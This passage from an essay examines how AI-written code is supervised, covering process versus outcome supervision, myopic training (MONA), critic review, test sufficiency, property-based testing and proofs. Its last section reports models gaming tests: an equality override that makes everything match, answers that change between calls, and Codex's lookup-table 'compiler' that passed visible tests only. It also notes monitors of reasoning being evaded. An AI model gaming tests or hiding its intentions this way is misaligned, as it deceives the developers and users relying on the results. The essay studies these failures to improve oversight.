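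*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tests review as an argument more directly. An assertion is a statement in the source about what must be true at that point, such as the invariant of the reversal loop. A correct and complete set of assertions would give a reviewer much of the argument. Kaufman and Murali asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether generated assertions were correct and complete. The programmers judged poorly and were too sure of their answers. Explanations in ordinary language made no overall difference.

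By contrast, the professionals at NASA knew fairly well how many faults they had found, possibly because stepwise abstraction made them work out for themselves what each piece of code did. Agreeing with an argument that a model has already written is easier, and a reviewer who does so may never notice a missing step.

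## The case that source code is itself an outcome

A reviewer who follows the invariant through the repaired reversal loop learns why the loop works, but not how the model wrote it. The model might have started from the invariant, remembered the loop from its training data, or tried five versions until one passed the tests. The file would be the same in each case. So one can argue that the source is just another product of the model, and that code review is also outcome supervision.

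*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), raises a similar objection to supervising an AI's plans. Byrnes imagines asking an AI to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. The AI thinks for a while and prints a first step, which is to list the technical approaches and the parts each one needs. It then thinks again and prints a smaller step, which is to search the papers and patents, and so on. Occasionally a person judges one of the printed steps, and the judgment becomes a training signal.

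When an AI prints its steps as it works, each step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody saw, so Byrnes found that calling this method process-based was "almost a shell game". The method is attractive because people seem to see what the AI is doing, since it is supposedly carrying out the step it has just printed during each spell of thinking. Byrnes also objected that the term confuses what people do when they train and run the AI with the hope that the printed steps are the only process that matters.

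A step in a printed plan describes what the AI will supposedly do next, while a line of source code specifies what a computer will do when somebody runs the program, perhaps years after the model wrote it. Writing the program and running it to get answers are therefore separate processes, and the source code is the outcome of the first and the instructions for the second.

### From the model to the answer

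The whole sequence has four links:

$$\text{internal computation} \to \text{trajectory} \to \text{source} \to \text{behavior}$$

The model that writes program B, the list of three leap years, uses an enormous amount of arithmetic to select each word and command in its trajectory. The trajectory might show the agent opening the test file and noting which years should return yes. The agent's edits produce the source, which contains the list of years. Running the source produces the behavior, including a wrong answer for 2004.

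Each link in the chain is the outcome of the one before it and the process behind the next. A tester who checks answers can therefore call the source code the process, while a reviewer who checks the source code can call the trajectory the process. Nobody can reliably infer an earlier link from a later one, because different trajectories can produce the same source code, and programs A and D give the same answers from different source code.

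In practice, agents usually run their programs before they finish, so test results enter the trajectory and influence later edits. The model also reads its own written reasoning as it works, so computation and trajectory alternate, like the thinking and printing in Byrnes's example. The written reasoning may be a poor account of the computation that produced it.

Training shaped the model's internal computation by its results, so that computation is not purely a process either. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that neural networks are always "in the outcomes-based regime to some extent", because each layer uses whatever numbers make the whole network work well. A supervisor who examines earlier and earlier steps will therefore never find one that is purely process. Whether code review counts as process supervision depends on which step one treats as the final product.

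### One job, described twice

Suppose a client asks for a leap-year function and describes the job as "return the right answers". A model delivers program D, which uses remainders by 25 and 16. A reviewer objects that nobody will understand it and asks for the calendar rule to be written out. Under the client's description, the reviewer is objecting to the method, and program D already does what the client wanted.

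Now suppose the client had asked the model to "deliver a maintainable program". Other programmers would have to read and change the function, so obscure code would be a defect in the product itself. The same review comment would then count as outcome supervision instead of process supervision, because the client described the job differently.

In mathematics, too, what counts as the outcome depends on the question. If a teacher asks how many face masks a man uses, the outcome is the answer, 12, and the working is the process. If the teacher asks for a proof, the proof is the outcome, and the process is whatever the student did on scrap paper.

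Software teams differ on whether source code is a means or an outcome. StrongDM's team forbids human review and judges its software by what users can do with it, so it treats the source as a means. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI wants code that future agents can read and maintain, so it treats the source as part of what its agents must deliver. Its tests and reviews therefore check different parts of the outcome.

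The label matters because people attach expectations to it. If the source is the outcome, a reviewer's verdict is an outcome measure, and Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to avoid giving a system an outcome measure to game. Byrnes expects some gaming even with careful audits. An AI that learns from the audits will make its steps look better than they are. Its explanations may also grow more elaborate until they become disinformation wherever the auditors can't check.

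### What the supervisor sees and what the training signal carries back

People also use "process-based" for two different things. For Stuhlmüller and Byun, whether supervision is process-based depends on what the supervisor looks at. They want people to break a task into parts they understand and to give "direct supervision of reasoning steps". They also want to limit the unseen computation inside each part, which would answer some of Byrnes's objection. A model that writes one short function at a time has less room for hidden work than an agent that returns after five hours with a thousand-line patch. Byrnes is open to such limits but doubts that an AI under them could do much useful work.

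Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, proposed a different kind of process-based supervision, which doesn't limit the AI's unseen thinking. Byrnes at first assumed that it did, and learned otherwise only after many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread. An AI could brainstorm for five hours with nobody able to follow its thoughts, then propose sending an email. Karnofsky would still call the supervision process-based, as long as the AI had no internet access or contact with people during those five hours.

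As Byrnes came to understand it, the proposal works like this:

1. The AI thinks inside a "box", where it can't affect the outside world.
2. It proposes an action that it can't take inside the box, such as sending an email.
3. For a small share of proposals, an auditor judges how reasonable the action looks before anybody carries it out.
4. Training uses that judgment to adjust only what the AI did since its previous action.

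The last item is a form of what Byrnes calls "myopic training". Suppose the AI sends a colleague a subtly misleading email, and the colleague's response makes the rest of the project easier. A reward for the finished project would reinforce the email, even though nobody noticed it was misleading. Karnofsky's proposal prevents this because the email earns no reward for the effects of the colleague's response. Byrnes agrees that it solves this problem, but not that it would stop an AI that already had dangerous goals.

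The difference is easy to write down. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the reward for step *i*. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the step credit for its own reward and for later ones:

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots$$

The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets it to zero, so the credit is just *r<sub>i</sub>*. To make the AI plan ahead anyway, the auditor includes in *r<sub>i</sub>* a forecast of how useful the step will be.

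Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a training method of this kind, called MONA, in a blog post. A commenter asked whether it meant using only process-based feedback. One of the three replied that MONA also stops later rewards from influencing earlier steps, and called this "a semi-orthogonal axis". A trainer can reward individual steps without blocking that influence.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent runs forty commands in a sealed sandbox and submits a patch, a reviewer approves it, and training reinforces everything the agent did. For Stuhlmüller and Byun, the question is whether the reviewer examined reasoning steps or a final result, and the answer is unclear because source code could count as either.

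For Karnofsky, whether source code is an outcome depends on where a step ends. For Byrnes, a step ends when the AI proposes something it can't do inside the box, so the forty commands would be part of the thinking and the patch would be a single proposal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) ends a step whenever the agent receives a reward or a response it could act on. Each command that returns output would then end a step, and the reviewer's approval would be credited to all forty. *MONA* advises trainers to make each step as large as the supervisor can accurately evaluate, which for a reviewer might be one function or one small patch.

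Unit tests can also satisfy the restriction on training signals. In MONA's coding experiment, test results reward the agent for writing the program, but that reward doesn't reach the earlier step of writing the tests. So a trainer can use test results without letting them influence earlier steps, or use a code review and let its verdict influence the whole trajectory. A safety argument that relies on blocking later rewards therefore doesn't support code review as such.

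### Reviewers who also see the trajectory

If the source is an outcome, a supervisor who wants to see the process should look at the trajectory. Byrnes gives another reason to do so. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. An auditor who sees only that proposal may have no idea whether it is good, because the reasons for it lie in the earlier work. A reviewer who sees only a patch can have the same difficulty judging it.

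Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested whether this extra context helps. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and controls its work. In their experiment, a second model, the critic, reviewed an agent's finished work. If the critic objected, the agent received the critic's findings and had one chance to revise.

Some critics saw only the task and the agent's changes to the files, while others also saw the agent's trajectory, including its reasoning, messages and actions. Zhang and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. "Task-first" critics began by listing the requirements, and "claim-guided" critics also treated the agent's assumptions and claims as hypotheses to disprove.

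The experiment used seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Each model had three attempts at each task. The table gives the average gain in success rate, in percentage points, over the same agents without a critic.

| Critic's instructions | Critic's material | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
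|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-guided | changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Claim-guided | changes and trajectory | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Task-first | changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task-first | changes and trajectory | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Every kind of review helped on average. Including the trajectory raised scores by about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised them by one point with claim-guided instructions but lowered them by 2.7 points with task-first instructions.

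These differences are small. Each figure rests on roughly 600 attempts, so 2.6 points is about 16 attempts and could well be luck. Oddly, the claim-guided critics in the first row who saw only the changes also had a higher Terminal-Bench baseline, 56.8% compared with 55.1% for the others. If we compare final success rates instead of gains, the trajectory's advantage with claim-guided instructions falls from 2.5 points to 0.8.

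On a third benchmark, review did worse when it included the trajectory. Zhang and colleagues asked agents for 18 visual or interactive products, such as games and a spreadsheet. Human raters then compared the results with and without review, not knowing which was which. Review based on the changes had a net preference of 21.2 points over no review, compared with 13.2 for review that included the trajectory. When the critics had to look at the rendered product, the gap narrowed, with net preferences of 23.8 and 21.6 points respectively.

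Critics that read the trajectory also cost 29–43% more on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving critics the task and the changes by default.

However, the experiment does not compare reading code with running it, because all the critics could run the program and were told to, with the warning that "a clean read settles nothing". One critic, which saw only the changes, found a fault by trying a line of text with the date before the internet address, which the agent's search pattern missed. Another, which also had the trajectory, tried a payment larger than the account balance and found that the agent's program wrote a minus sign where the original program didn't. Both critics found the fault by trying an input, so the trajectory may have added little.

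The two coding benchmarks also score only the final result, so the success rate wouldn't show that an agent had copied answers from a test file if its program passed. The trajectory could help a supervisor notice the copying. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning caught more reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs, although training the model against such a monitor could teach it to hide its intentions.

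### The source is what runs

A defender of code review can reply that source differs from a model's other outputs because the computer actually carries it out. Consider program C with a comment added:

```
def leap(year):
    # Century years must be divisible by 400
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The comment resembles a printed step in Byrnes's example. It describes a calculation, but nothing ensures that the program performs it, and here the program doesn't. Python ignores the comment and executes the line below it. A reviewer who reads that line sees the rule that the program will use to produce the answer for 1900.

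A model's written working in mathematics doesn't guarantee that those steps produced its answer. The model that wrote "there are 2 days in a day" still reached the right answer, and we can't tell from its working whether the false claim affected that answer. With program B, anyone can delete 2000 from the list and see the answer for 2000 change.

I think the reply succeeds for the program's own process, with one exception. A function might be a single line that sends the year to a language model and returns its answer. A reviewer could understand that line completely and still not know how the function determines whether 1900 was a leap year, because the answer is computed inside another model.

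The reply doesn't apply to the process by which the model wrote the program. Suppose one model includes the century rule because the calendar requires it, and another includes it because it predicts that a hidden test will include 1900. Both write program A. The difference doesn't matter to someone who needs only a leap-year function, but it matters to a developer who is training the models, because the second model may leave out the next rule that it predicts won't be tested.

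## When passing the tests settles what the program does

A model might leave out a rule because it predicts that nobody will test it. This succeeds only if a wrong program can pass the tests, which is sometimes impossible. Whether it is possible depends partly on which programs the model might have written.

Let *D* be the set of permitted inputs, *S*(*x*) the answer that the specification requires for input *x*, and *P* a class of programs. A set of tests *T* is exhaustive relative to *P* if

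$$\forall q \in P:\quad \bigl(\forall x \in T:\ q(x) = S(x)\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(\forall x \in D:\ q(x) = S(x)\bigr)$$

In other words, every program in the class that gives the right answers on the tests gives the right answers everywhere.

If the class contains only the four leap-year programs A to D, the years 1900 and 2004 are an exhaustive set, because they reject B and C and leave only correct programs. Romanik and Vitter's *Using Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension to Analyze the Testing Complexity of Program Segments* defines a test set in almost the same way and shows that a class of *n* programs never needs more than *n* − 1 tests, because each of the other *n* − 1 programs needs at most one well-chosen input to rule it out.

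A model can write any Python program, and even for some much smaller classes of programs, no finite set of tests can settle what every program does. Romanik and Vitter consider programs that make one simple comparison and then output one of two simple formulas. One such program always outputs *x* + 2 because its comparison is always true. For any finite set of test inputs, the largest of which is *m*, another such program could output *x* + 2 up to *m* and *x* − 2 above it, and it would pass every test.

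To exclude such rivals, the tester must either run every permitted input or know something about the program besides its test results.

### Testing every input

MIT's example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers would take centuries to test in full, but a function of a single 32-bit number can be tested on every input. The standard 32-bit format for numbers with a fractional part has 4,278,190,080 finite values, so at a million tests a second, one function would take about 71 minutes. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision*, Zimmermann (2020) ran the single-input functions of two widely used libraries, from GNU and Intel, on all of these values and checked the results against MPFR, a library that guarantees correct rounding. Testing every input isn't practical for the power function, which takes two inputs.

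After a search like this, nobody needs to read the source to know what the function returns, as long as it always gives the same answer to the same input. A function that reads the computer's clock could pass all four billion tests today and fail tomorrow, because the clock is a second input that the tester never varied.

### Knowing the form of the program

Suppose a sports league wants a function that returns the number of matches in a season when each of *n* teams hosts every other team once. The right answer is *n*(*n* − 1), a polynomial of degree 2, meaning its highest power of *n* is *n*². A tester tries 0, 1 and 2 teams and expects 0, 0 and 2 matches.

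If the program also computes a polynomial of degree 2 or less, passing those three tests proves that it is right for every *n*. The difference between the program's output and the right answer is a polynomial of degree at most 2, and it is zero at three points. A polynomial of degree at most *d* can't have more than *d* zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the difference is always zero. In general, *d* + 1 tests are enough for polynomials of degree up to *d*.

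If the tester doesn't know the degree, the same tests prove very little. The formula *n*(*n* − 1)² also gives 0, 0 and 2, but for three teams it gives 12 matches instead of 6. Adding tests doesn't solve the problem, because for any finite set of inputs, some polynomial is zero at exactly those inputs. A program that adds this polynomial to the right answer passes every test and is wrong on all other inputs.

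The limit on the degree usually has to come from the source. Here is an odd but possible version of the function:

```
def matches(n):
    return (n + 3) * (n - 4) + 12
```

Anyone can see that this multiplies two factors containing *n* and has no branches or loops, so its degree is at most 2, though a reader may not see at once that it equals *n*(*n* − 1). Passing the three tests establishes that it does. Combining this brief reading with the tests is easier than checking the algebra, and more conclusive than running a thousand tests without looking at the code.

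### Four hundred years

A similar argument settles program D, the leap-year function whose remainders by 25 and 16 might put off a reviewer. A tester runs it on every year from 1801 to 2200 and compares the answers with a trusted list. Any other year differs from exactly one of these by a multiple of 400, and the calendar repeats every 400 years. So if the program *f* also satisfies

$$f(y + 400) = f(y)$$

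for every year *y*, it is correct for all years.

A reader can establish this rule without understanding why program D works. The program uses only the year's remainders after division by 25, 16 and 4. All three numbers divide 400, so adding 400 to the year leaves the remainders unchanged.

Without the rule, 400 tests aren't enough. A longer version of program B could list all 97 leap years in the tested range and pass every test, but still give the wrong answer for 2204. The tester could check the rule itself on more years, but a longer list would pass those tests too.

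There is a way to get the rule without reading the model's code at all, which is to impose it from outside:

```
def leap_any_year(year):
    return leap(1801 + (year - 1801) % 400)
```

This wrapper replaces each year with its counterpart between 1801 and 2200 and then calls the model's function. For 2204, it passes in 1804. If the model's function passes all 400 tests and always returns the same answer for the same year, the wrapper is correct for every year, even if that function only looks up answers in a list. Somebody has to read the wrapper, but it is one line long and stays the same when the model writes a new version of the function.

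### Reliable and valid tests

Goodenough and Gerhart gave a general account of such arguments in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They studied criteria for choosing tests, such as "run every line at least once". Many different test sets can satisfy the same criterion. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, restates their two conditions in logic. Write *C*(*T*) if the test set *T* satisfies the criterion, OK(*d*) if the program is correct on input *d*, and pass(*T*) if it is correct on every input in *T*. Then

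$$\text{Reliable:}\quad \forall T_1, T_2:\ C(T_1) \wedge C(T_2) \Rightarrow \bigl(\text{pass}(T_1) \Leftrightarrow \text{pass}(T_2)\bigr)$$

$$\text{Valid:}\quad \forall d \in D:\ \neg\text{OK}(d) \Rightarrow \exists T:\ C(T) \wedge \neg\text{pass}(T)$$

A criterion for choosing tests is reliable if the program passes either all or none of the test sets that satisfy it. The criterion is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, it fails at least one of those test sets.

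Goodenough and Gerhart proved that if a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing a single test set that satisfies it shows the program is correct. Suppose the program passed one such set but was wrong on some input. Validity means that it would fail another such set, and reliability means that it would then have failed the first too, which it didn't.

Program C shows why both conditions matter. The criterion "any four years" is valid because some sets of four include 1900, but it isn't reliable because the program passes on the set 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024. Requiring "exactly those four years" makes the criterion reliable, since only one set satisfies it, but not valid, since that set doesn't expose the mistake.

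Goodenough and Gerhart also gave examples in which tests that run every statement, every condition or even every path through a program can still miss an error. Program C has one line and no branches, so a single test on 2024 covers all of it but doesn't reveal that the century rule is missing. Coverage measures only how much of the existing code the tests run, so it can't show that code is missing.

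Their theorem is useful only to someone who can show that a criterion is reliable. Bougé therefore regards testing as a special case of proof, in which a mathematical argument shows that the tests are good enough and a computer then runs them. For the league function, that argument is the one about the degree.

Testers often rely on a weaker argument of the same kind. They divide the inputs into groups and assume that if the program is right for one member of a group, it is right for all of them. The calendar rule gives four groups, and a tester might try 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, one year from each. These tests catch program C, but program B passes all four because it treats 2024 and 2004 differently, even though they are in the same group. The groups come from the specification, and a program may divide the inputs differently.

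Another approach is to assume that the program is at least close to correct. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, looked for test data that would demonstrate correctness as long as the program was not "pathological". That may be a fair assumption about a competent programmer who is trying to follow the specification. Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, considered the opposite case, an antagonist who knows the tests and adjusts the program to pass them while leaving it wrong. Such a programmer could have written Program B, so a tester who wants to rule it out can't assume that the author was honest.

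### Properties and generators

Testing 400 years requires 400 expected answers. A property-based test replaces them with a rule that every output must obey. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool for testing Haskell programs this way. The programmer writes the rule and, where necessary, a generator of random inputs. QuickCheck then tries 100 inputs by default and reports any whose output breaks the rule.

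One of their examples is a function that reverses a list. Writing + for joining two lists, they give three properties:

$$\text{rev}([x]) = [x]$$

$$\text{rev}(xs + ys) = \text{rev}(ys) + \text{rev}(xs)$$

$$\text{rev}(\text{rev}(xs)) = xs$$

A function that returns every list unchanged satisfies the last property, that reversing a list twice gives back the original, so that property alone is a poor test. But only a correct reversal satisfies the first two properties for all lists. The first requires a single-element list to stay the same, and the second requires the reversal of two joined lists to equal their separate reversals joined in the opposite order. Since any longer list can be split into single elements, these two properties determine its reversal.

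The first input that breaks a rule may be long and confusing. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, added a step that looks for a smaller failing input. Programmers now call this shrinking, and Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, does it automatically. If the faulty reversal loop failed on a list of 30 numbers, shrinking might reduce the list to [0, 1], which the loop turns into [1, 1].

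Here is a Hypothesis test for a sorting function:

```
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(items):
    result = my_sort(items)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(items)
```

The first line is the generator, which draws lists of whole numbers. The first assertion checks that the output is in order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass this check, because an empty list is never out of order. The second assertion rules out that function by requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same numbers appearing the same number of times. Together, the two assertions permit exactly one output for each list of whole numbers. For [3, 1, 3], that output is [1, 3, 3].

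The rule is then complete, but the test still checks it on only a sample of lists, and that sample may cover less than the number of tests suggests. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded those that weren't in order, which eliminated most of the long ones. All 100 tests passed, but only 19 used a list with more than one element. They fixed this by writing a generator that produces ordered lists directly.

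They also tested an algorithm for unification, which tries to make two expressions match by filling in their variables. The algorithm had no errors, but some of the properties did. Getting the properties right was perhaps more work than writing the algorithm.

### How many random tests are enough

Suppose a program is wrong on a share *ε* of the inputs, and a tester draws *N* inputs independently at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − *ε*, so the probability that all of them miss it is

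$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

To bring this down to *δ* or less, it is enough to choose

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Between 1801 and 2200, program C is wrong about 1900, 2100 and 2200, so *ε* is 3/400. A hundred random years miss all three with probability 0.47. For a 95% chance of catching the program, *δ* is 0.05 and the formula gives 400 draws. The exact calculation, without the exponential approximation, gives 398. The range contains only 400 years, so two more tests would be enough to check each year once and be certain of catching the program.

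Program B is wrong about 94 of the 97 leap years, so it passes ten random tests only about 7% of the time. Random tests catch a crude cheat like this much more easily than an honest mistake about century years.

| Fault | Share of inputs with a wrong answer | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Program B | 94 in 400 | 12 |
| Program C | 3 in 400 | 398 |
| Pentium division | about 1 in 9 billion | about 27 billion |
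| One particular 64-bit value | 1 in 2<sup>64</sup> | about 5.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The last row describes a program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular 64-bit number. At a billion tests a second, finding the fault with 95% probability would take about 1,750 years. A reader might find it in a minute, since the source could contain a line comparing the input with that number.

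The 95% is the chance that a program as bad as program C would have failed, not the chance that a passing program is correct. A function wrong about only one of the 400 years would still pass 398 random tests 37% of the time.

Hamlet was uneasy about such calculations. In one, 45 successful tests give 90% confidence that a program works at least 95% of the time. Hamlet thought 45 tests far too few and objected that the number doesn't depend on the size of the program or of its input domain. The arithmetic is correct, but "95% of the time" means on 95% of inputs drawn from the distribution the tester used. If the program processes radar signals, inputs drawn uniformly at random will almost never resemble a real signal, so success on them is weak evidence of how the program will behave in use.

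The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the program before drawing the tests. If a model writes *M* programs and the user keeps one that passes, every bad program among them has had a chance to get lucky. The probability that at least one does is no more than *M* times the probability for one program, so the tester needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A thousand programs that are each as bad as program C require 1,321 tests instead of 400. The increase is modest because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of *M*. But the formula no longer applies if the model can see the tests and revise its program to fit them.

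For some functions, a user can work around rare faults that sampling will never find. Romanik and Vitter describe a way to do this for a function that should return its input unchanged, and it also works for one that should triple a 64-bit number, ignoring any overflow. The user draws a random number *y* and runs the program *p* twice to compute *p*(*x* + *y*) − *p*(*y*) instead of *p*(*x*). The result is 3*x* as long as *p* is correct for both inputs. If *p* is wrong for only one input, the chance of using that input is at most 2 in 2<sup>64</sup>, whatever *x* is. But this method relies on multiplication distributing over addition, and most specifications have no similar property.

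### Property-based tests written by models

Good properties are hard to think of, which is one reason most programmers still test with individual examples. AI models can now do some of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent read 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages, propose properties the code was meant to have, based on the code or its documentation, and test them with Hypothesis.

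The agent produced 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. They chose the 50 from the 80% of reports that a model scored highest, so the rates for all 984 may be lower. One real bug was in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, where a function that should produce only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

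Another report shows how a reasonable property can be wrong. The agent tested whether a function for calculating the date of Easter always returned a Sunday. For the Julian calendar, it often didn't. The maintainers replied that the function worked as intended and that differences between calendar systems explained the result, though they agreed this was confusing. The test had found a disagreement about the specification, which testing more random dates could not have resolved.

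Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) compared property-based tests with ordinary example-based tests in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*. They took 16 faulty reference solutions from HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, and had a model write both kinds of test. Each kind caught 11 of the faulty programs, and together they caught 13.

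The programs that only one method caught are more informative than the totals. One function calculated Fibonacci numbers too slowly. The property was weak, requiring only that the results not be negative, but the property tests caught the problem because their generator went up to 100 and the function timed out. The examples missed it because they stopped at 35. Another function was wrong for zero and negative numbers. The examples caught this because they included such inputs, but the generator for the property tests started at 1, so more random tests would not have caught the error.

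Tanaka and colleagues removed 7 of 146 properties and 48 of 468 examples before making the comparison because those tests were incorrect. If nobody had removed them, a failed test would not have proved that the program had a bug.

The largest results so far come from Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. They ran Maaz and colleagues' agent with a newer model on ten large programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. By October 2026 they had filed 180 bug reports, of which developers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet answered 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and other people had also reported the remaining 44. Developers had fixed 23 of the new bugs.

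Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or similar failures. In the rest, the program ran normally but gave a wrong result, which a test can detect only if it includes some rule about what the right result is. For example, a text replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned a null value instead of an empty string when the text to search was empty. The agent's test compared the function with Python's equivalent, and ArangoDB's developers merged a fix the next day.

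A model first discarded what it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. The low number of rejections therefore does not mean that the tests were nearly always right. In a separate experiment, the researchers examined 30 randomly chosen failures of the agent's tests, and only nine were genuine.

The study also gives reasons to be cautious about what a pass shows. The agent's test discarded any generated query that PostgreSQL rejected, so it could not detect a database that wrongly rejects valid queries. On the two compilers, a specialized tool called MetaMut found 23 crashes in 12 hours, while the agent's tests found four, none of them among the 23. The agent tested only 30 features of each compiler, but this kind of limitation is typical, since somebody always has to decide which features to test.

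Some documented behavior hardly shows in a program's output. The manual for the job scheduler cronie explains which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a given line. The agent found a clever way to test this. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so the test wrote 1,000 of them and then added the line in question. If cronie reported a problem, it had read the line as a setting. A programmer with the source could have looked at the code that makes the decision.

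### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every input at once, as the invariant did for the repaired reversal loop, but people make mistakes in proofs. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs. A person writes the specification and the proof in a formal language, and the assistant accepts the proof only if every step follows from its fixed rules.

Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because the proof assistant only has to check an argument it is given. The same model can write both the program and the argument, since even a dishonest model can't make an invalid step valid.

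For the leap-year function, the theorem to prove is

$$\forall y:\quad \text{leap}(y) \iff (4 \mid y \;\text{ and }\; 100 \nmid y) \;\text{ or }\; 400 \mid y$$

where the vertical bar means "divides". Programs A and D satisfy it, and programs B and C don't, so no valid proof exists for either of them. Unlike the three tests for the league function, this check doesn't need any assumption about the form of the program. It does depend on the proof assistant, and on the formal definition of the programming language matching what the computer really does.

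The proof assistant checks the source, so the user no longer has to read it, but the user does have to read the theorem. If the theorem said only that years divisible by 400 are leap years, there would be a valid proof of it for Program C and also for a function that returns yes for every year. Similarly, somebody could prove that a sorting function's output is always in order even if the function always returns an empty list.

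A theorem may also cover fewer cases than its reader assumes. Claessen and Hughes designed electronic circuits in a system that could pass them to an automatic theorem prover, but they used and formally verified each circuit only for particular input sizes. When they also tested random sizes with QuickCheck, they often found that they had forgotten to define one of the cases. A theorem about outputs also doesn't limit how long a program takes, so a correct but hopelessly slow Fibonacci function could still have a valid proof.

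The specification for leap years or sorting is a line or two long and much easier to read than a clever program. The specification for a refund policy with dozens of exceptions is harder to read. An accountant can check a list of example refunds, but probably can't read the theorem that is supposed to cover them all. Somebody who knows both the policy and the formal language has to check the theorem against the policy, which may take as long as reviewing the program would have.

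## Programs that pass the tests without solving the task

Most test suites aren't exhaustive, and most programs come without a machine-checked proof. A model can therefore often pass the tests without solving the task, with a special-cased program like B or a test-overfitted one like C. An agent that can edit the test files may also make a wrong program pass by altering the tests, for instance by deleting the one for 1900 or changing its expected answer to yes.

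Altering a test or copying its answers into a program is hard to do by accident, but anyone who forgets the century rule will write program C, which is test-overfitting. A failed test looks the same in both cases, so it is difficult to measure how often models cheat.

Some tricks don't fit these categories neatly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, describe a case in which GPT-5 left the tests alone but changed what it means for two things to be equal. A leap-year version would look like this:

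```
class Answer:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def leap(year):
    return Answer()
```

Python lets programmers define how `==` works for a new kind of object, so a function can return an object that counts as equal to everything. If `leap` returns such an object, it passes a test that `leap(1900) == False`, but it would also pass a test that `leap(1900) == True`. GPT-5 made an error code in Django, a framework for building websites, count as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how many times it was called and gave a different answer the second time a test called it with the same input.

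### Features that work only one at a time

The tasks in SpecBench are much larger than a leap-year function. Zhao and colleagues ask agents to build 30 pieces of systems software, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). On average, each task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. Each visible test exercises one feature, while most hidden tests combine several. The agent's specification states that people will use the features together. A reference program passes both suites, so it is possible to pass the hidden tests.

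One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each operation. A hidden test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by a column from the departments table, and filter the groups. In one program, the grouping code couldn't handle columns that came from a join, so this kind of query failed. That program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

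The most blatant case came from a task to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked under AIDE, a search procedure that keeps many versions of a program and develops the most promising ones. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a real compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" calculated a short fingerprint of the source code it received, looked up the fingerprint in the table, and produced instructions to print the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

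Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table instead because it compared versions by their scores on the visible tests. A user would have been much better off with the genuine compiler, although it was far from finished.

Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so those scores could hardly be used to tell good programs from bad ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search procedure. Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably reduce the gaps, and in some settings the largest gaps grew.

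Larger tasks also had larger gaps. The abstract of *SpecBench* puts the increase at 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The text puts it at about 27 and explains that this is the increase in the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. It is not the increase for a typical run. Between the JSON parser and the kernel, a line with this slope rises by

$$27 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{110{,}000}{1{,}500}\right) \approx 50 \text{ points}$$

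The runs are scattered widely around the line (*R*² = 0.21). Size here means the length of the reference program, a rough measure of how many features have to work together.

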